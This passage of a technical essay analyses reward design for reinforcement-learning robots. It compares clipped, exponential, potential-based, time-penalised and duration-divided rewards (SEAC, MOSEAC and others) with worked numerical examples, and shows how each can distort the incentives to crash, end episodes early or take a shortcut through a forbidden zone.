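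The default settings in LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot_config.py* turn this option on and set the weight of the separate termination penalty to zero. Rudin and colleagues don't mention clipping, so a reader who rebuilt the reward from their paper's list of nine terms would get a different reward.

When the total reward at each step is clipped at zero, continuing an episode is never worse than ending it, because no later step can have a negative reward. But if penalties outweigh the task reward at every step, staying upright and falling both earn zero, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. The robot also gets the same reward for a slightly bad movement as for a terrible one if both penalties exceed the task reward. With a task reward of 1, for example, reducing the penalty from 20 to 2 leaves the total at zero.

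Clipping also weakens penalties that are severe but brief. Suppose two robots each earn a task reward of 1 at every step for ten steps. One moves steadily and has a penalty of 0.5 at each step, while the other jolts once, with a penalty of 10 at that step and none at the others. Without clipping, the totals are 5 for the steady robot and 0 for the jolting one. With clipping, they are 5 and 9, because the reward at the jolting step rises from −9 to 0. If a jolt could break a motor, the designer would want the steady motion, but the clipped reward favours the jolting one.

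This matters less once the robot walks well, because its total reward is then nearly always positive and clipping rarely changes it. Rare, violent movements that would make the total negative are still penalised too little.

### Shrinking the reward exponentially

A smoother remedy is to add up the positive terms and the negative terms separately, then use the negative total to shrink the positive one. Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, trained a four-legged robot called Mini Cheetah with

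$$r = r_{\text{pos}} \, e^{0.2\, r_{\text{neg}}}.$$

The positive part rewards the robot for following the commanded speed and turning rate, each with a weight of 3, and for the timing of its steps. The negative part includes penalties for slipping feet, torque, tilting and jerky commands. The stated purpose of this design is to keep the reward positive and discourage the robot from ending the episode early. Each additional unit of penalty removes 18% of the remaining reward, so the robot loses a lot when it is doing well and very little when it is doing badly.

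The reward is not always positive. When the robot is told to stand, the step-timing term can fall to −0.09 for each foot, or −0.36 in total. If the robot were also following its commands very badly, the positive part could drop below zero, and extra penalties would then raise the reward. This should be rare, but the same reversal occurs in any product when the task reward is negative.

Ji and colleagues also subtract 10 for a fall. Perfect tracking earns 6 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that runs well can lose about 600 in later rewards by falling, and the extra 10 makes little difference. Early in training, a robot whose penalties have shrunk its reward to 0.01 per step loses only 1 in later rewards, so most of the deterrent comes from the 10. The real robot ran at up to 3.75 metres per second, which shows that the formula can produce a capable controller but not that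 a plain sum would have failed.

Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, adopted the same form for a robot that can walk with many different gaits. They were concerned that it might abandon its task or end the episode early if the penalties overwhelmed the task reward. Their formula is

$$r = r_{\text{task}} \, e^{0.02\, r_{\text{aux}}},$$

where $r_{\text{aux}}$ is the weighted sum of the negative terms. Its coefficient is a tenth of Ji and colleagues', but the two can't be compared without the weights inside the exponent. A collision of the thigh or calf has a weight of −0.02, so as printed it would reduce the reward by only 0.04%. That is so little that 0.02 may really be a divisor, in which case one collision would cost 63%.

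*Guided Reinforcement Learning for Omnidirectional 3D Jumping in Quadruped Robots* (2025) uses a steeper version, which multiplies a reward for landing near the target by $e^{-P^2}$, where $P$ is the sum of the penalties. The table compares the formulas for a task reward of 2. Each system measures penalties on its own scale, so only the shapes are comparable.

| Total penalty $P$ | Plain sum | Clipped sum | $2e^{-0.2P}$ | $2e^{-P^2}$ |
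|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.64 | 0.74 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | −8.0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.00 (to two decimals) |

With the squared version, small penalties barely reduce the reward and large ones remove nearly all of it. The robot then gains almost nothing by reducing a penalty from 10 to 3, much as with clipping. In the jumping experiment, the penalties fell to a small value within about 250 training steps, and the total reward levelled off after 2,000. The designers take this as strong evidence for their formula, but a summed reward might have produced a similar curve. Each episode in that experiment is a single action that sets the whole jump, so the robot can't end it early or prolong it. The exponential only keeps the reward positive and stops an inaccurate or infeasible jump from scoring well.

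Like clipping, the exponential formulas give too little weight to brief, severe penalties. With Ji and colleagues' coefficient, the steady robot earns 9.05 over ten steps and the jolting robot earns 9.14, even though the jolting robot's total penalty is twice as large.

### Rewarding progress without changing the best policy

Some extra terms are only hints to help the agent learn. A designer might reward a humanoid for keeping its body upright because this helps it learn to run, without wanting it to stay upright at the expense of running. Potential-based shaping is a way of adding such hints. The designer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, that is higher in more promising states, and rewards the change in it:

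$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $n$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero once the episode has ended, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That term depends only on where the agent started, not on what it does, so it gives the agent no reason to end the episode early or prolong it. The delivery robot would gain reward as it approached the customer's door but couldn't keep collecting it by waiting there.

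*LEAP* (2026) uses a closely related reward for a four-legged robot navigating terrain with dangerous drops. The robot earns reward for reducing the estimated cost of reaching the goal. If it walks aside to look at the ground and then returns, its gains and losses cancel, and it loses only time. The full reward also penalises each step and falling, so the designers still have to balance those two penalties.

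Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested how useful such shaping is for a simulated humanoid that learns to run. They started with rewards for speed and turning, penalties for effort and jerky commands, and a penalty of 100 for ending the episode. They then added three terms to encourage an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres, and symmetrical legs that don't turn inwards or outwards. One version rewarded these directly at every step, and another rewarded only improvements in them.

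Over ten training runs of each version, the potential-based rewards made learning only slightly faster, but their results varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 without hints. The versions differed most when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each hint from a tenth of its normal value to ten times it, which changed performance far less with potential-based rewards. With large direct rewards, the robot put the hints ahead of running. The reward for staying upright was especially harmful because a running body naturally leans and sways.

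The theory predicts this, since a term that can't change the best policy should have little effect on the final behaviour, whatever its weight. For the same reason, potential-based shaping can't replace a penalty the designer cares about. The robot with direct rewards had an average body height of 0.596 metres, close to the target of 0.60, while the one with potential-based rewards averaged 0.639. If the target were a requirement, the direct reward would have been the better choice.

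The experiment departed from the theory in one respect. Jeon and colleagues found that discounting the potential made learning unstable, so they set $\gamma$ to 1 in the shaping formula but kept 0.99 for the return. The shaping reward then becomes

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + 0.01\,\Phi(s').$$

The part in brackets leaves the best policy unchanged, but the last term directly rewards being in a promising state. Its weight here is only 0.01, whereas the direct version rewarded an upright body with a weight of 5. The change also removes an oddity of the discounted formula, which subtracts 1% of a robot's potential from its reward for every step it spends in the same good position.

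Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), however, report that methods guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged often perform poorly in practice. The guarantee concerns the best policy, which training may never reach, and it doesn't ensure that a hint will help the agent learn. In the humanoid experiment, robots without hints tended to run with their legs turned inwards, and both kinds of hint corrected this. Since the potential-based hints barely change which policy is best, they probably helped training find a better policy that the original rewards already favoured.

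## Charging for time and energy when the agent chooses how long to act

When every action lasts equally long, counting steps is the same as counting seconds. But some agents choose both which action to take and how long to hold it. A robot that does this can decide rarely on an open road, which saves computation, and often near an obstacle, where it needs closer control.

When an agent chooses how long each action lasts, time and decisions need separate penalties, because limiting one doesn't limit the other. Wang and Beltrame point out in *Deployable Reinforcement Learning with Variable Control Rate* (2024) that an agent penalised only for its decisions could spend a year on one of them. An agent penalised only for elapsed time has the opposite incentive, to decide as often as it can. The designer has to choose how to penalise each, and whether to add the penalty to the task reward or multiply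 the reward by it.

### Three ways to charge for time

Suppose that finishing a task is worth $B$ and takes $T$ steps of equal length. The designer could subtract a cost for each step, discount the reward, or divide it by the time taken:

$$B - cT, \qquad B\gamma^T, \qquad B/T.$$

All three make a quick finish better than a slow one, but they differ when the time is uncertain. The table compares a plan that always takes 10 steps with one that is equally likely to take 1 or 19. The reward for finishing is 1.

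| Rule | Always 10 steps | 1 or 19 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 0.01 per step | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Discount by 0.9 per step | 0.349 | 0.518 |
| Divide by the number of steps | 0.100 | 0.526 |

With a fixed cost per step, only the average time matters, and both plans average 10 steps. Discounting favours the gamble because finishing in 1 step instead of 10 gains 0.55, while finishing in 19 instead of 10 loses only 0.21. Division favours it even more. None of these rules suits a courier whose customers care about punctuality, because the cost would have to rise more than proportionally with time. If the cost equals the square of the number of steps, the reliable plan costs 100 and the gamble costs 181 on average.

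The rules also differ in how much a delay reduces the agent's reward. If the designer subtracts 0.01 per step, an extra step lowers the total by 0.01 whether the parcel is worth 1 or 100. Discounting and division both multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks with time, so a delay removes more when the parcel is worth more. With a discount factor of 0.9, each extra step removes 10% of the remaining reward. With division, a second step halves the reward, but a twentieth removes only 5%. Discounting and division also shrink losses, so the agent has a reason to delay them.

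Designers often subtract a penalty at each step and also discount the return. Discounting shrinks the later penalties, so the total penalty rises more and more slowly as $T$ grows. With $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the total penalty is 6.5 for the reliable plan and averages 4.8 for the gamble. The agent is indifferent between the two only if there is no discounting.

### Discounting by the second instead of by the action

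Standard algorithms apply the discount factor once per action, so when the agent chooses how long its actions last, the discount depends on the number of actions rather than the time elapsed. Suppose a delivery robot can reach the door in 1 second with 50 actions of 0.02 seconds, or in 10 seconds with 10 actions of 1 second. With a discount of 0.99 per action, the fast delivery keeps 61% of its value and the slow one keeps 90%, so the robot prefers the slow one. With a discount of 0.99 per second, the figures are 99% and 90%, so it prefers the fast one.

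A process in which the time between decisions varies is called a semi-Markov decision process. Karimi, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Decision Frequency with Continuous Options*, use one for an algorithm called CTCO, which chooses a short movement and its duration together. For an action $a$ held for $d$ seconds, the value of the best behaviour satisfies

$$Q(s,a,d) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\int_0^d e^{-\rho u}\, r_u\, du \;+\; e^{-\rho d} \max_{a',d'} Q(s',a',d')\Big],$$

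leaving out two extra terms that their algorithm uses. The integral adds up the reward earned while the agent holds the action, and $\rho$ sets how quickly the value of later rewards falls with each second. A discount factor of 0.99 per second corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.01.

With this form of discounting, splitting an action into shorter ones does not change its value. If the agent earns 1 per second and $\rho = 0.1$, holding an action for one second is worth 0.952. Holding it for half a second and then repeating it is worth $0.488 + 0.951 \times 0.488$, which is also 0.952. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer long actions, and may have reason to prefer short ones, because each new decision is a chance to correct a mistake. But frequent decisions can make learning harder, because each has little effect and the agent needs many to reach its goal. To counter this, Karimi and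 colleagues subtract a small constant for every decision. In their simulated tasks, CTCO performed equally well at different control frequencies, while the standard methods they compared it with got worse at high ones.

The same problem arises when the designer, not the agent, changes the length of an action. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026) trains controllers for an engine in which combustion waves travel round a ring-shaped chamber. The interval between decisions, $\Delta t$, differs between experiments, so a fixed discount factor would make some controllers look further ahead in time than others. The paper instead fixes a time window $T_h$ and chooses the discount factor so that

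$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} = \frac{T_h}{\Delta t}.$$

With a window of 10 time units, decisions every 0.5 units need a discount factor of 0.95, and decisions every 0.1 units need 0.99. In one of the control setups, adjusting the factor in this way worked better than using the same factor at every interval.

Discounting by the second still requires the designer to choose a rate. Wang and Beltrame (2024), in *MOSEAC*, report that CTCO did worse than ordinary fixed-rate agents in their tests. They attribute this to discount factors that became very small and damaged long-term planning, which can easily happen if the rate doesn't suit the task. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99 per hundredth of a second, a single one-second action cuts the value of later rewards to 37%. They also object that CTCO doesn't optimise how long a task takes. This is only partly right, because a reward at the goal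 loses value with every second of delay.

### A price for each decision

Making a decision itself takes resources. On a robot, it uses the onboard computer, and in a greenhouse or hospital, it may require someone to inspect the crop or examine the patient. In *When to Sense and Control?*, Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) consider both a fixed penalty per interaction and a cap on the number of interactions. They note that without either, the agent would interact as often as the system allowed.

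One example is a pendulum that the agent has to swing upright and balance. With a penalty of 0.1 per interaction, the agent cut its interactions from 200 to 24, making long pushes on the way up and short corrections at the top. It could still do the task when limited to five interactions. In the greenhouse simulation, a higher penalty greatly reduced the number of interactions without affecting performance. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) also penalises the agent only when it makes a new choice, because repeating the previous action needs almost no computation.

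Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2025), in *TARC*, tested this kind of pricing on real robots. For an action held for $k$ steps, the agent's reward is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^j r_j - c,$$

and the discount before the next decision is $\gamma^k$, so both the reward and the discount follow elapsed time. Only $c$ depends on the number of decisions.

One experiment tested a range of per-decision penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that could decide up to 50 times a second. Penalties of 0.001 or less didn't reduce the number of decisions. Between 0.001 and 0.005, the robot decided much less often and walked equally well. At 0.05 and above, its task performance collapsed. This is unsurprising given the scale of the task reward. An episode has 1,000 steps and earns a task reward of about 30, so deciding at every step would subtract 1 point at a penalty of 0.001, 5 points at 0.005 and 50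 points at 0.05.

By contrast, a toy car that had to skid backwards into a parking space hardly changed its decision rate when the penalty changed, because it could do the manoeuvre with few decisions anyway.

Sukhija and colleagues also let the designer set a budget for how many decisions the agent may make. During training, the penalty on decisions automatically rises when the agent exceeds the budget and falls when it stays below. On average, the number of decisions the agents made differed from the budget by less than 5%. The four-legged robot did about as well as one that decided at every step when its budget was at least 60% of the maximum rate, but did worse at 30% or 40%.

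On the real four-legged robot, the penalised agent made 365 decisions per 1,000 steps and earned a higher task reward than an agent that decided at every step. Choosing when to decide seems to matter, as well as deciding less often. In simulation, agents fixed at the penalised agents' average rate of 20 decisions a second earned similar rewards on average but were far less consistent. Their average rewards ranged from 21.5 to 31.7 across five training runs, compared with 29.7 to 30.6 for the penalised agents.

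The weight of computation relative to error can also change during a task. Saz Ulibarrena and Portegies Zwart (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Time-Stepping in the Chaotic Gravitational Three-Body Problem*, trained an agent to set the precision of a simulation of three stars. Small time steps are accurate but slow. The reward is the sum of a bonus for speed and a penalty for error, with the penalty divided by the number of steps so far. Letting the error grow from one part in 100 million to one part in 10,000 lowers the reward by about 270 points at the first step but only 2.7 at the hundredth. Switching from the finest setting to the coarsest gains 3 points at any time, so the agent should refuse to trade that much accuracy for speed early on but accept the trade later.

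The trained agent often skipped the precise setting when stars passed close to each other late in a run. Saz Ulibarrena and Portegies Zwart explain this by noting that earlier errors rarely shrink, so extra precision achieves little once the error is large. The falling penalty is another possible reason.

### SEAC: subtracting time and decisions

Soft Elastic Actor-Critic (SEAC), the algorithm in *Deployable Reinforcement Learning with Variable Control Rate*, subtracts both costs from the task reward:

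$$R = a_t R_t - a_e\, e - a_\tau\, t.$$

Here $R_t$ is the task reward for the action, $e$ is the energy used to make one decision, and $t$ is the action's duration in seconds. Wang and Beltrame assume that every decision uses the same amount of computation, so they measure energy by the number of control steps. This measure leaves out the energy the motors use, so a robot that accelerates violently with three decisions counts as using less energy than one that rolls gently with ten.

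They tested SEAC on a simulated 20-kilogram vehicle that has to reach a goal on a map two metres wide without hitting an obstacle. It can hold each action for 0.01 to 1 second. Reaching the goal earns 100, crashing costs 100, and any other action costs 1 for each metre that still separates the vehicle from the goal. All three weights are 1, and so is the energy per decision, which gives

$$R = R_t - 1 - t.$$

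One decision therefore adds the same penalty as one second. Driving for a second incurs a penalty of 2 with a single action and 101 with 100 short actions. Without discounting, the time terms over an episode add up to the total time and the energy terms to the number of decisions, so the total penalty is the sum of the two quantities the designer wanted to reduce.

The trained agent typically started with one or two long pushes and then made shorter corrections near the goal. It used about 25% fewer steps than a standard SAC agent that decided five times a second, and it finished sooner. The standard agent had no incentive to save steps, though, so the comparison shows that SEAC can make fewer decisions but not that a summed reward is the best way to achieve this.

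Every action that doesn't reach the goal has a negative reward in SEAC, so crashing early can be better than carrying on. Wang and Beltrame don't work out when this happens, but their settings are enough to calculate it. Suppose the vehicle wanders about 1 metre from the goal, using actions of 0.01 seconds. Each action costs 1 for distance, 1 for the decision and 0.01 for time. An episode can last 500 steps, and the discount factor is 0.99 per action, so the total cost is

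$$2.01 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{500}}{0.01} \approx 200.$$

Crashing at once brings a total penalty of about 101, made up of 100 for the crash and about 1 for the decision and the time. Wandering brings a larger penalty than this after 70 steps. If the vehicle were sure to reach the goal eventually, continuing would be better than crashing at once as long as it needed no more than 109 wandering steps first.

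### MOSEAC: dividing the reward by the duration

The same researchers' later algorithm, Multi-Objective Soft Elastic Actor-Critic (MOSEAC), keeps the charge for decisions as a subtraction but turns the charge for time into a factor:

$$R = a_m R_t \frac{t_{\min}}{t} - a_e.$$

The factor is 1 for an action of the shortest allowed duration, $t_{\min}$, and smaller for longer actions. The weights start at $a_m = 1$ and $a_e = 0.1$, and the algorithm adjusts both during training. Wang and Beltrame argue that multiplying strengthens the reward when the agent does the task both well and quickly, and that it balances the two aims naturally.

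They used a similar simulated vehicle but larger task rewards, with 500 for reaching the goal and −500 for a crash. Any other action earns the distance from the start to the goal minus the remaining distance. The table applies the starting weights to the two large rewards and omits the 0.1 for each decision. These figures, and those for the three plans below, are calculated from the published settings and don't appear in the paper.

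| Duration of the action | Factor | Reaching the goal | Crashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 1 | 500 | −500 |
| 0.1 s | 0.1 | 50 | −50 |
| 1 s | 0.01 | 5 | −5 |

The factor shrinks the crash penalty by the same proportion as the reward for reaching the goal, which is the usual problem with multiplying a negative reward by a penalty factor. An agent that expects to hit the obstacle loses 495 fewer points if it does so during a one-second action than during the shortest one.

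Even when the reward is positive, the factor penalises only the duration of the action that earns it, so time spent on earlier actions may barely reduce the return. The table compares three ways of reaching the goal, leaving out the rewards and penalties for distance and discounting by 0.99 per action. Each algorithm has its own published task reward, so only the order within a column matters.

| Plan | Total time | SEAC return | MOSEAC return |
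|---|---|---|---|
| One action of 1 s | 1 s | 98 | 4.9 |
| An action of 0.99 s, then one of 0.01 s | 1 s | 96 | 495 |
| Five actions of 1 s, then one of 0.01 s | 5.01 s | 84 | 475 |

SEAC's rule puts the plans in a sensible order. MOSEAC's rule gives the slowest plan, with six decisions, almost 100 times the return of the plan that takes one second and one decision. This gap comes from the last action, because reaching the goal earns a reward of 500 during a very short action and 5 during a long one. Of the three plans, a fast one still has the highest return under MOSEAC, but it beats the slowest only because it uses fewer decisions. Stretching its first action from 0.5 to 0.99 seconds would not change its return.

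The effect is different when the agent earns its reward gradually. Suppose the task reward for each action is the distance covered. Dividing by the duration turns this into the average speed, which sounds like a good thing to reward. But if every action on a route lasts $t$ seconds, the rewards for the whole route add up to

$$\sum_i \text{distance}_i \times \frac{t_{\min}}{t} = \frac{t_{\min}}{t} \times \text{length of the route}.$$

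Speed cancels out of the total because a faster agent earns higher rewards but collects fewer of them. It gains from finishing sooner only because it incurs fewer per-decision penalties and the discount applies fewer times. Halving the duration of every action doubles the total, so the factor encourages short actions rather than early completion.

### Tests of the two algorithms

Wang and Beltrame compared the two algorithms on 300 simulated driving tasks, using the best SEAC agent they had trained.

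| Average per task | SEAC | MOSEAC | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (control steps) | 3.193 | 3.120 | 0.020 |
| Time (seconds) | 0.935 | 0.905 | 0.004 |

MOSEAC used 2.3% fewer steps and 3.2% less time. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no true difference. The p-value for time appears to count only differences in MOSEAC's favour, since the reported test statistic of −2.669 gives 0.004 that way and 0.008 if differences in either direction count. For energy, the statistic of −1.823 would normally give 0.034 counting one direction or 0.068 counting both. The reported value is lower, which may be due to the many ties, where both agents used the same number of steps.

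Even if both differences are real, they are between two trained agents, and testing those agents on more tasks can't show whether training again would give the same result. The comparison also reports steps and seconds without a success rate, and crashing early can keep both numbers low.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of multiplication. MOSEAC adjusts its weights during training, while SEAC's weights are fixed. The published task rewards differ too. In the SEAC paper, the agent receives 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty for the remaining distance, while in the MOSEAC paper it receives 500 and a reward for progress. The MOSEAC paper doesn't specify which of these rewards the SEAC agent was trained on. The penalty per decision is 1 for SEAC but starts at 0.1 for MOSEAC. Wang and Beltrame credit the multiplied reward for the improvement, but any of these differences could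 have caused it. Testing their explanation would require training agents with each formula several times, on the same task reward and with fixed weights tuned equally carefully.

The difference was larger in a racing game. In *Reinforcement Learning with Elastic Time Steps*, Wang and Beltrame (2024) trained agents to drive a lap in Trackmania, where a car earns reward for each stretch of track it covers. They recorded 30 laps with each algorithm.

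| Algorithm | Control steps per lap | Lap time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| MOSEAC | 690.8 | 43.4 |
| SEAC | 759.5 | 46.1 |
| CTCO | 760.9 | 48.5 |
| SAC, 20 decisions a second | 956.1 | 47.6 |

MOSEAC used 9% fewer steps than SEAC and finished 6% sooner. Most of the saving in steps came from the shorter lap time, because the average action was only slightly longer (0.063 seconds, compared with 0.061). The car earns its reward gradually, so its speed doesn't affect the multiplied total, at least when the actions are equally long. The shorter lap time is therefore weak evidence that the factor itself made the car drive faster.

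The game also avoids MOSEAC's main weakness because it has no crash penalty to shrink. It doesn't detect damage or crashes, and the task reward ignores collisions. The agents could choose a rate of 5 to 30 decisions a second, which keeps the factor between 1/6 and 1. In the driving simulation, the factor could fall to 1/100.

Wang and Beltrame tuned SEAC's training settings separately, so they leave it out of their comparison of learning speed. The difference in settings also affects the lap times. MOSEAC's lap times have a standard deviation of only about a quarter of a second, which shows that the trained agent drives consistently but not that training is equally reliable. MOSEAC needed about 20 million steps to reach its best performance, which would take nearly 350 hours at 16 steps a second. All the experiments together took a little over 1,320 hours.

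*Variable Time Step Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications* (Wang and Beltrame, 2024) later applied MOSEAC to a real robot, the 4.2-kilogram wheeled Limo, in an arena three metres wide with four forbidden zones. The robot could hold each action for 0.02 to 0.5 seconds. On 100 simulated tasks, MOSEAC averaged 10.13 steps and 4.34 seconds, compared with 11.66 steps and 4.46 seconds for SEAC. That is 13% fewer steps but only 3% less time, so MOSEAC mainly learned to hold its actions for longer, for 0.43 seconds on average instead of 0.38. When the task reward is positive, the factor $t_{\min}/t$ favours shorter actions, so the penalty for each decision, the discount per action or the changing weights must have outweighed it.

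On the real floor, the robot's path differed from the simulated one by an average of 3.6 centimetres. MOSEAC used 11.4% of the main processor and 2.8% of the graphics processor, compared with 16.8% and 13.8% for an SAC agent that decided 10 times a second. These savings show the benefit of deciding less often, which Sukhija and colleagues also achieved with a plain sum. The reported trials on the real robot compare MOSEAC only with its own simulation and with SAC, so they provide no further evidence on how it compares with SEAC's summed reward.

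### Whether trained agents meet the bad cases

A trained SEAC agent is very unlikely to wander for 500 steps, since it averaged about three in the 300 driving tasks. The calculation matters more at the start of training, when an agent that can't steer may wander for a long time. Even then, crashing on purpose isn't easy in this simulation, because the obstacle has a radius of only 5 centimetres. An agent that can steer into it can probably also steer to the goal, which is worth 200 more than crashing. The danger is greater for a walking robot, because it can fall over without learning anything first.

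Crashing can also lose less reward than continuing under MOSEAC. With the starting weights, a vehicle that stays as far from the goal as it began loses 0.1 per step, or about 9.9 over 500 discounted steps, while one that crashes during a one-second action loses 5.1. But a vehicle that gets even slightly closer to the goal can recover the 0.1 by using short actions, so the incentive to crash is weaker than under SEAC.

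Shrunken penalties are a more realistic concern, because trained MOSEAC agents do use long actions. Their actions in the driving tasks lasted 0.29 seconds on average, which reduces the crash penalty from −500 to −17 at the starting weights. On the Limo, an action of average length reduces the penalty for leaving the arena from 100 to 4.7 and the penalty for entering a forbidden zone from 30 to 1.4.

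The agent chooses each action's duration separately, so the goal reward need not shrink in the same proportion as the penalties. The agent can enter a forbidden zone during a half-second action, for a penalty of 1.2, and reach the goal during a very short one, for the full 500. The goal reward is then over 400 times the penalty instead of 17 times. With a discount factor of 0.99 per action, arriving one step sooner is worth nearly 5 points, so a shortcut through the zone increases the agent's return if it saves a single step. At the full penalty of 30, the shortcut would have to save about seven steps.

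The published averages don't show whether the robot learned to do this, since they leave out the length of the final action and the number of times the robot entered a zone. To prevent it, the designer could multiply only the positive task rewards by $t_{\min}/t$ and subtract the crash and zone penalties in full. There would still be almost no penalty on total time, unlike with SEAC's simple penalty per second.

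The length of an action affects safety as well as time and energy use. Sukhija and colleagues warn that a robot holding an action can't respond to a disturbance until its next decision, and that it has no reason to decide sooner unless the reward penalises the unsafe state. A robot near an obstacle should check its surroundings again soon, but under MOSEAC's formula the penalty for a collision is smallest when the robot has committed to its longest action.

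## How the size of each term sets the strength of the training signal

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can determine whether training finds that policy. A learning algorithm has settings with fixed values, such as the learning rate and how strongly it encourages random exploration. Settings that work with rewards near 1 may fail with rewards near 1,000. Adding penalties to the task reward can give totals of a very different size from multiplying them, so the choice affects training even when both methods favour the same behaviour.

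### Reward explosion

Many algorithms train an actor network, which chooses actions, together with a critic network, which estimates the expected return from those actions. If rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ and the discount factor is $\gamma$, the return is at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return can be 100 times as large as the largest reward, so an agent that earned 500 at every step would have a return of 50,000.

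Reward explosion is training made unstable by rewards so large that the agent's value estimates become inflated. The inflation starts because the actor moves towards actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic rates some of them highly by mistake. Suppose two actions are each worth 100, and the critic's estimate of each is equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low. The higher of the two estimates is 105 three times out of four and 95 otherwise, so it averages 102.5. The critic also learns from its own estimates for the next state, which spreads the error backwards through the episode. If the same overestimate of 2.5 arises at every step, the total error $B$ satisfies

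$$B = 0.99\,(B + 2.5),$$

which gives 247.5, more than twice the true value. The actor then prefers the actions with the most inflated estimates, and the critic learns from those estimates in turn.

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) proves that this kind of overestimation occurs in actor-critic training and measures it on simulated robots. Its method trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, which greatly reduces the bias. MOSEAC, the algorithm that divides its task reward by the action's duration, also has two critics.

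A neural network that has to produce larger values becomes more sensitive to each update, so multiplying every reward by a hundred doesn't simply multiply the errors by a hundred. In a tiny network whose output is the product of two equal weights, each weight must be 1 to output 1, and raising both by 0.01 changes the output by about 0.02. To output 100, each weight must be 10, and the same adjustment changes the output by about 0.2. A step size that was safe at first can therefore start to overshoot as the values grow. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) reports that the bias in value estimates increases severely when rewards vary on a large scale.

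Inflated value estimates don't prove that the rewards were too large, because estimates can also explode when rewards are ordinary. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained critics with very wide layers, no internal normalisation and several updates for each step of experience. They stopped a run if the critic's average estimate passed a million or its training error passed 100 million. On a simulated walking robot, 31 of 64 runs that differed only in their random seed reached one of these limits within 80,000 steps, while no runs did on HalfCheetah. Adding a normalisation layer to the critic prevented the failures on the walking robot but lowered the median return.

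### The size of products and sums

The size of a product depends on how many factors it has. Ten scores of 0.5 multiply to about 0.001, and ten factors of 2 multiply to 1,024. Scores below 1 also shrink the learning signal. For the ten scores of 0.5, the slope of the product with respect to any one score is $0.5^9$, or about 0.002. The geometric mean and the ordinary average of the same scores both have a slope of 0.1, about 50 times as steep.

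A plain product also changes in size as the agent improves. If all ten scores rise from 0.5 to 0.8, the product grows about 110-fold, from 0.001 to 0.107, while the average grows only 1.6-fold. Training settings that suit the product early in training may therefore not suit it later.

When terms are added, the usual danger is that one huge term makes the others negligible. Neuroflight, the drone system that Mysore and colleagues set out to improve, puts a weight of 1 on reducing the tracking error and 100 on sudden changes in the motor signals. Low motor use earns up to 1,000 while the drone is rotating nearly as commanded. Demanding more than full power from a motor and leaving a motor idle during a commanded rotation each have a weight of a billion.

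With these weights, asking one motor for a millionth more than full power cancels the largest possible reward for low motor use. A critic that predicted a billion-point penalty to within 0.001% could still be wrong by 10,000 points, far more than any of the smaller terms is likely to contribute. Once the agent reliably avoids both billion-point penalties, the smaller terms can guide it. But if exploration triggers either penalty again, that penalty will outweigh all the other terms.

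Normalising the total doesn't solve this. If one step in 1,000 incurs a billion-point penalty, the standard deviation of the total is about 32 million. Dividing by that number shrinks the penalty to about 32, but also shrinks a task reward of 1,000 to about 0.00003.

Mysore and colleagues found that minor changes to Neuroflight's network or simulator could make training break down. They blame an over-engineered reward. Mismatched scales among the reward terms are plausibly part of the reason, but from this observation alone we can't separate their effect from that of the other features of a heavily tuned system.

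### Clipping and rescaling

Atari video games have very different scoring systems, so designers of early agents that played them often clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. This keeps the training signal small but can change which policy is best, because a 10-point item then earns the same reward as a 1,000-point one.

Multiplying all rewards by a constant, often 0.1, avoids that problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) found that this rescaling could have a large but inconsistent effect across tasks and scaling factors. One standard task, making a humanoid stand up, had rewards in the millions. The paper called for a more principled approach than choosing a constant by hand.

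PopArt, a method from 2016, rescales the values the critic learns to predict, using their running average and spread. Whenever the scale changes, PopArt adjusts the critic's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. The rewards don't change, so the best policy doesn't change either. But if the critic learns only the total, PopArt scales all the terms by the same factor, and a small term stays just as small relative to a huge one.

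### Reward size and exploration

Soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm that SEAC and MOSEAC extend, adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + \alpha H_t\big)\Big],$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of its choice at step $t$ and $\alpha$, the temperature, sets how much randomness is worth. If the designer multiplies every reward by $c$, each term becomes

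$$c\,r_t + \alpha H_t = c\Big(r_t + \frac{\alpha}{c} H_t\Big).$$

The factor $c$ outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best. Multiplying the rewards by $c$ is therefore equivalent to dividing the temperature by $c$.

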